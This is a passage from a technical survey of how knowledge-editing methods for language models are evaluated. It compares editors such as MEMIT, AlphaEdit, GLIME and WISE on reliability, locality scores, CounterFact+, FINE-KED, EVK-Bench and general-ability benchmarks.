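| Retrieval | 96.2 | 84.9 | 72.6 | 51.1 | 56.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.1 | 56.5 | 47.2 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Fine-tuning with merging | 67.4 | 62.0 | 56.6 | 50.3 | 58.4 |

Retrieval clearly performed best, though it roughly doubled the time per query. It helped little with two-step questions because it found both necessary facts only 10% of the time. As in MQuAKE, these questions never name the entity that links the two facts. Merging slowed learning at first but overtook plain fine-tuning after about 100,000 updates.

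The scoring is probably less strict than QAEdit's. Thede and colleagues list 82% of the questions as unsolved by the models they studied, yet the unedited models' average accuracy is between 41% and 50%. Partial credit for matching tokens would explain the difference. The last column shows how often the model correctly answers a similar question, so learning new facts can raise the score. This is not locality in the usual sense, by which an unedited model would score 100%.

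Retrieval's lead over merged fine-tuning is largest, at 29 points, on the original questions, which the retrieval method has stored word for word. On questions in a character's voice, the lead falls to 16 points, which is still wide. The weight editors that Thede and colleagues tested scored far below both methods.

### Free-generation scores in 2026

Some papers on editing have since adopted stricter scoring. *CrispEdit* (2026) follows the protocol from *The Mirage*, both with and without the instruction, and limits answers to 40 tokens. It uses teacher forcing in only one table. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) makes every model generate its own answer and notes that several earlier studies had used teacher forcing. ALOE requires an exact match.

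Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, report both kinds of score. Their editor, GLIME, trains on each new edit together with a few earlier ones and examples of preferred responses to unrelated prompts. It also keeps new weight changes orthogonal to earlier ones. After 743 sequential zsRE edits, reliability changed as follows from teacher forcing to free generation (in per cent):

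| Editor | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 37.8 → 2.1 | 41.4 → 2.4 |
| WISE | 37.9 → 7.3 | 46.3 → 23.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 88.2 → 53.8 | 98.4 → 35.4 |
| GLIME | 91.5 → 67.0 | 94.8 → 41.7 |

On Qwen, the scoring method changes which editor comes first. AlphaEdit leads by 3.6 points with teacher forcing, but GLIME leads by 6.3 when the models generate freely. Teacher forcing therefore raises AlphaEdit's score more than GLIME's.

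### Surface compliance: can the model choose its new answer?

Even a correct, freely written answer might depend on the form of the question. Gu and colleagues tested this by asking edited models to choose between the old answer and the new one. In their example, an edited model wrote that Superman belongs to the "DC Universe" but chose its old answer, "New Gods", when given both options. They call this surface compliance, in which a model repeats the new answer without adopting the fact.

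They made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 with three editors that change weights. They left out editors such as GRACE and WISE because these store edits separately from the model's original knowledge. The last column shows how often the model chose the new answer (all figures in per cent):

| Editor | Teacher forcing | Exact match, free generation | Judge | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
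| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 37.3 |

AlphaEdit's edits succeed about as often in multiple choice as in free generation. RLEdit and UltraEdit barely improve on the unedited model in multiple choice, where the prompt lists the old and new answers and asks for a letter. This is surprising for RLEdit, because its new answers were on average thousands of times more probable than the old ones when the model was given the edit prompt.

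Gu and colleagues also added short passages to the prompt. When a passage supported the old answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model. They take this as a sign that edited knowledge is fragile. But retrieval systems rely on models following passages in their prompts, so the result is weak evidence of whether the edited model had learned the fact.

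Their last experiment edited the same facts three times: first to the true answer, then to a false one, then back to the true one. At each stage, they measured how often the model chose the latest answer (in per cent):

| Editor | First edit | Changed to a false answer | Changed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

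None of the editors returned to its first score, and AlphaEdit lost the most. Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to traces that earlier edits leave in the weights. But each round also added 1,000 edits, and AlphaEdit often deteriorates as edits accumulate. A control with 2,000 unrelated edits between the first and last measurements would separate the two explanations.

The multiple-choice test shows that some edits fail to carry over to a new format, but it is less clear whether the model has "adopted" the fact. RLEdit's edits work for most rewordings, with 64.8% exact matches, but fail when the model has to pick a letter. A simpler explanation than mimicry is that RLEdit trained the model to produce an answer after a question, and choosing a letter is a different task. GRACE has a more extreme form of the same weakness, since a few words before the question were enough to keep its gate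 closed and stop its edits from working.

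## Measuring what an edit disturbs: the 2026 audit of locality scores

Locality scores are meant to detect when an edit makes a model lose old answers, which can happen even if it gives every new answer correctly. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) audits these scores and finds that the usual ones can stay almost constant while an editor disturbs the model more and more. It proposes comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit, without reference answers.

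### The three usual scores

Their example is an edit that moves Watts Humphrey from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Another person, Mike, also works at the Illinois institute and should stay there. An evaluator who asks "Where does Mike work?" can score the edited model in three ways:

| Score | Name in the audit | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
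| Exact match | S-accuracy | The model writes exactly "Illinois Institute of Technology" |
| Token match | T-accuracy | With teacher forcing, each token of that answer that the model ranks first earns partial credit |
| Comparison | C-accuracy | The model finds "Illinois Institute of Technology" more probable than "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" |

Papers normally use token match on zsRE and the comparison on CounterFact. Meng and colleagues introduced the comparison for CounterFact, and it needs a false answer, which zsRE doesn't supply. All three scores depend on the dataset's own answer. Strictly, measuring locality means comparing the edited model with the unedited one, so these scores measure it properly only if the unedited model already gave the dataset's answer.

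### Three objections

Liu, Xu and colleagues checked this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 before any editing. They sampled 2,000 locality questions from each dataset, let the model answer freely, and used another language model, GPT-5-nano, to judge whether each answer agreed with the reference. They then scored the two groups of questions separately (all figures in per cent):

| Dataset | Answers that agreed | Score | Score when they agreed | Score when they didn't |
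|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 33 | Exact match | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| zsRE | 33 | Token match | 40.6 | 37.6 |
| CounterFact | 51 | Exact match | 35.7 | 0.0 |
| CounterFact | 51 | Comparison | 97.6 | 81.2 |

The first objection is that the unedited model often doesn't give the reference answer. It was already wrong on two-thirds of the zsRE questions, where a change from one wrong answer to another could go unnoticed.

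A question can also have more than one acceptable answer. A model that writes "MIT" fails an exact match with "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Even when Llama 3's answer meant the same as the zsRE reference, the two strings almost never matched.

Finally, fluent phrases score well whatever the question. Once the evaluator supplies "Massachusetts", a model will probably continue with "Institute of Technology", even if it has no information about the person. This explains why token match on zsRE is nearly as high for questions the model got wrong as for those it got right. The comparison score's 81.2% is weaker evidence of the same problem, because a model that can't name Mike's employer may still have enough information to assign the true one a higher probability than a false one.

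### KL divergence and top-k overlap

The proposed scores look at the model's prediction immediately after the question, before it has written anything. Let $p(w)$ be the probability of the next token $w$ before the edit and $p'(w)$ its probability afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{p'(w)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Top-k overlap is easier to interpret. If $S_k$ and $S'_k$ are the sets of the $k$ most probable tokens before and after the edit, then

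$$\text{Overlap}_k = \frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{k}$$

An unedited model always scores 100%. A small $k$ gives a strict test, and a larger one also detects changes among less likely tokens.

Suppose that only five tokens could follow the question about Mike, with these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Mike | 0.15 | 0.05 |
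| Massachusetts | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Chicago | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The KL divergence is

$$0.50\ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.30} + 0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.40} + 0.15\ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.05} + 0.06\ln\tfrac{0.06}{0.20} + 0.04\ln\tfrac{0.04}{0.05} \approx 0.22$$

The top token changes from "Illinois" to "The", so top-1 overlap is 0%. Top-2 overlap is 100% because the same two tokens are the top two in both columns. Top-3 overlap is 67% because "Massachusetts" has replaced "Mike". If the rest of each institute's name is equally likely, this question still counts as a success under the comparison score, although "Massachusetts" has become more than three times as probable.

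The example also shows that the new scores, although they avoid reference answers, still don't distinguish a change in wording from a change in belief. A model that starts with "The" may go on to write "The Illinois Institute of Technology", which is the same answer, but top-1 overlap would record a complete change.

### Weakening MEMIT's protection ten-thousand-fold

MEMIT's formula includes a weight $\lambda$ that sets how strongly it preserves old keys. Liu, Xu and colleagues lowered this weight from 1,500,000 to 150 and made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in one batch at each setting:

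| $\lambda$ | Exact match (%) | Comparison (%) | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap (%) | Top-10 overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 21.3 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 |
| 150,000 | 23.8 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 23.4 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| 1,500 | 23.1 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| 150 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 |

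The comparison score falls by only 2.6 points across the five settings, from 89.7% to 87.1%, while top-1 overlap falls by 21.3 points. A reader who saw only the comparison scores could conclude that 2,000 edits had done the model almost no damage. Exact match is even more misleading, since every edited model scores higher than the unedited one.

The comparison score does, however, rank the five edited models correctly, but its range is so narrow that real differences look negligible. This problem is most severe on Llama. The score varied more on the other two models in the audit, falling between the strongest and weakest settings from 85.5% to 68.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 77.8% to 68.4% on GPT-2 XL.

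On zsRE, token match rose from 38.5% for the unedited Llama 3 to 42.9% at the weakest setting, even though top-1 overlap there was only 29.4%. Perhaps the edits taught the model to start with a bare answer, as zsRE's references do. This would raise token match and lower overlap without any loss of knowledge, so part of the low overlap on zsRE may reflect a change in style.

### Ten editors on two datasets

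Liu, Xu and colleagues then used both kinds of score to compare ten editors, again with 2,000 edits in a batch. These are some of the results for Llama 3. The usual locality score is the comparison on CounterFact and token match on zsRE (all figures in per cent):

| Editor | CounterFact reliability | Usual locality | Top-1 overlap | zsRE reliability | Usual locality | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
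| None | 7.6 | 89.3 | 100 | 38.1 | 38.6 | 100 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 53.1 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 92.3 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 71.2 | 90.8 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 61.2 | 93.2 | 47.8 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 2.6 | 71.0 | 36.7 | 1.7 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ by half a point on the comparison score but by 5.6 points on overlap. Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's projection, which protects old knowledge only approximately. PMET, a variant of MEMIT, has the second-highest token match on zsRE of the ten editors, yet it changed the model's first token on 87% of the questions.

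#### Do the rankings agree?

A good locality score should rank editors similarly on both datasets. Kendall's $\tau$ measures this agreement by counting the pairs of editors that are ranked in the same order on both. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Model | Usual locality scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.11 | 0.62 |
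| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.18 | 0.72 |

On Llama 3, top-1 overlap alone reaches 0.97. Whenever it separates two editors on CounterFact, it puts them in the same order on zsRE.

The figure of 0.10 exaggerates the contrast somewhat. It averages the agreement for exact match (0.28) with the agreement between comparison scores on CounterFact and token match on zsRE (−0.09). Those two scores measure different things, so their rankings could differ even if both were sound. Agreement also shows only that a score is consistent, not that it is correct. Even so, 0.28 is low, and ranking editors by the usual scores on one dataset does little to predict their ranking on the other.

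#### Why WISE comes first

WISE had the highest overlap on CounterFact, at 97.7%, but only 18.0% of its edits succeeded. The unedited model already preferred the new answer in 7.6% of cases. On Qwen, WISE's overlap was 99.4% and its reliability was 13.8%, compared with 13.7% without any edits. WISE's overlap was probably high because its edits had little effect, which is visible only in the reliability score.

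WISE's results also suggest that overlap can miss damage. On Llama 3, WISE's overlap is 21 points higher than MEMIT's, but its comparison score is 4.3 points lower. The comparison covers whole answers, while overlap covers only the first token. WISE may leave the first token unchanged but alter later ones, for example if the text of an answer opens its gate.

### The audit's limits and later use of its scores

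Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction at one position can't represent a whole answer, which may depend on later tokens or have valid alternatives. They also judged the scores against the strength of MEMIT's protection, which doesn't fully determine locality. They tested only batch editing because, in sequential editing, each edit alters the hidden states that the next one depends on, which would have made the effect of $\lambda$ harder to isolate.

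*KLOD* measures KL divergence at more positions, and the ranking of AlphaEdit and LocFT-BF depends on which positions are used. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, the divergence within unrelated prompts was 3.5 for AlphaEdit and 2.5 for LocFT-BF. At the positions that predict the answer, it was 4.8 for AlphaEdit and 10.1 for LocFT-BF. KLOD's own editor had the lowest values, 0.1 and 1.1. Its training loss includes KL divergence on the edit prompts, so it was trained to keep this measure low, though not on the test prompts.

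A second test also supported the audit's figures. In June 2026, Huang and colleagues applied the same scores to 200 edits per dataset. On CounterFact, they found a top-1 overlap of 77.4% for MEMIT and 71.4% for AlphaEdit, both within one percentage point of the audit's results. Their own editor, JNO, reached 83.6% on CounterFact. On zsRE, it reached 76.8%, compared with 45.1% for MEMIT.

### CounterFact+: mentioning the edited fact first

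A better score can't reveal damage that the test questions never trigger. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, edited GPT-2 so that the Louvre was in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then continued "Obama was born in", the edited model answered "Rome". They call such unwanted associations "loud facts".

Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The usual neighbourhood prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is". CounterFact+ puts a sentence before it saying that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and the model should still answer "French".

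These are the comparison scores for single edits to GPT-J, in per cent:

| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 63 | 20 |
| FT-L | 79 | 54 | 25 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 42 |

The unedited model also loses 20 points, probably because models tend to repeat a word that has just appeared. ROME and MEMIT lose more than twice as much. FT-L, the limited form of fine-tuning, moves from joint last to first among the three editors.

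A likely reason is that ROME and MEMIT tie the edit to the subject's name, so a question about Montesquieu alone barely triggers it. If the prompt names Darrieux first, her name triggers the edit fully, and attention can carry its effect to the question about Montesquieu. Users often mention one person and then ask about another, so CounterFact's isolated prompts probably understate this kind of damage.

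Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also used KL divergence, almost three years before the audit. Their values are far smaller than the audit's, at about 0.00001 for MEMIT on CounterFact+. They may have averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, although the formula uses a sum, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be compared directly.

### FINE-KED: other facts about the same subject

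CounterFact+ still tests only facts about other subjects. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces FINE-KED, which tests each of 3,085 edits on a different fact about the same subject. One edit changes the father of US senator Mitch McConnell to Muhammad al-Jawad, and the test prompts the model for McConnell's country of citizenship.

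A language model rated how closely the two relations resemble each other, which divides the questions into easy, middle and hard. The table shows how often Llama 3 still gave the correct answer, with the comparison score on CounterFact's neighbours in the last column (in per cent):

| Editor | Easy | Middle | Hard | Average | CounterFact neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 85.9 |
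| Fine-tuning | 69.4 | 63.0 | 49.6 | 62.8 | 7.0 |
| ROME | 56.8 | 50.7 | 47.8 | 53.0 | 77.3 |
| MEMIT | 64.6 | 54.9 | 62.6 | 61.5 | 80.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 68.1 | 59.2 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 78.5 |
| DiKE | 72.7 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 70.6 | 82.8 |

ROME lowers the model's score by 28 points on other facts about the edited subject but by only 9 on neighbouring subjects. Fine-tuning preserves more facts about the edited subject than ROME does, but it makes the model give the new answer for nearly all the neighbouring subjects too. An editor's rank therefore depends on which kind of fact the test includes.

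The difficulty levels predict the damage poorly, since MEMIT, AlphaEdit and DiKE all do worse on the middle questions than on the hard ones. FINE-KED also scores answers against a reference, so the audit's first two objections apply to it. They apply less strongly than on zsRE because the unedited model gets about 81% right.

DiKE, the paper's own editor, uses a small trained network to split the subject's hidden state into a part related to the edited fact and a part related to everything else. It then modifies MEMIT's update:

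$$\Delta W = (I + W_3^\top W_3)^{-1}\,\Delta W_{\text{MEMIT}}$$

The matrix $W_3$ describes how the unrelated part responds to a change in the subject's hidden state. If $W_3$ stretches a direction by a factor $s$, DiKE divides the write in that direction by $1 + s^2$, so $s = 3$ leaves a tenth of it. Other facts about the subject share the edited fact's address, so DiKE protects them by changing the write.

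A simpler fix is to include a few of the subject's other facts as constraints when computing the new value. With three such facts per edit, ROME's average rose from 53.0% to 62.3%. Someone has to collect those facts for every edit, whereas DiKE trains its network once.

### EVK-Bench: points between sentences

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, do without written test questions for part of their benchmark, EVK-Bench. They take the input vectors of a CounterFact prompt and add random noise to the subject's tokens, the relation's tokens or all of them:

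$$\tilde E = E + \Delta, \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \quad \sigma = 0.3$$

The 6,000 test points are three noisy versions of each of 2,000 prompts. The first score, embedding stability, is the cosine similarity between the model's final hidden states before and after editing. The second, text stability, is the same measure taken on 5,000 ordinary prompts that are related to the edits but have no single right answer.

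After 1,000 edits to Llama 3, embedding stability was 52.1% for ROME, 83.7% for MEMIT and 83.3% for AlphaEdit. Text stability was 50.6%, 71.4% and 74.0%, respectively. Penalizing changes at such noisy points raised AlphaEdit's embedding stability to 84.4%, its text stability to 74.7% and its CounterFact locality from 77.2% to 80.0%.

Liu and colleagues argue that conventional benchmarks overestimate these editors, because the editors score above 90% on reliability and much lower on EVK-Bench. But reliability is a success rate and EVK-Bench uses cosine similarity, so a score of 83% means different things on each and the gap proves little. It is also unclear at how many of the points the output should stay the same. A point with only a little noise is close to a rewording of the edit, so a good editor should change the output there. The noise also has the same strength for every model, although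 the size of the input vectors varies between models. EVK-Bench is therefore more useful for comparing editors on one model than for judging how much harm an edit does.

### General-ability tests

Researchers also look for damage by testing the edited model on standard benchmarks. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) uses a common set of four: GSM8K for mathematics, RTE for whether one sentence follows from another, Natural Questions for factual recall, and BoolQ for yes-or-no questions about a passage. Other papers use MMLU or tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

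These exams have exposed severe damage:

- *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that thousands of simultaneous edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit substantially lowered scores in mathematics, sentiment analysis and inference. WISE also damaged Mistral 7B.
- In *HiEdit* (2026), most editors' scores on Llama 3 fell sharply after 5,000 sequential zsRE edits. HiEdit's own editor stayed close to the unedited model on most tasks after 10,000.
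- *ManiEdit* (2026) tested edits with longer, free-text answers on Qwen2.5-7B. After only 100 of them, two earlier editors, AnyEdit and RECT, had near-zero accuracy on three GLUE tasks. Guessing would score about 50% on such two-way choices, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers at all.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, trace this collapse to repeated edits gradually disrupting the dominant singular directions of the weight matrices, the directions in which a matrix has its largest effect. General abilities depend heavily on these directions. Their add-on, REVIVE, keeps edits out of them, and it preserved much more of the models' general ability in runs of up to 20,000 edits. *BetaEdit* (2026) also tracks MMLU over 10,000 edits and attributes its editor's success to limiting both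 the total change in the weights and the effect on preserved knowledge.

A good exam result doesn't show that an edit was selective. *KLOD* reports both measures after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3. Ability is the average over five tests, and locality is agreement with the unedited model's own predictions (in per cent):

| Editor | Reliability | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
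| None | 0.9 | 100 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9 | 6.4 | 60.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

UltraEdit and KLOD have the same general ability, but UltraEdit preserves 6.4% of the predictions on neighbouring facts, while KLOD preserves 44.8%. AlphaEdit has better locality than UltraEdit but far lower general ability, so neither measure can replace the other.
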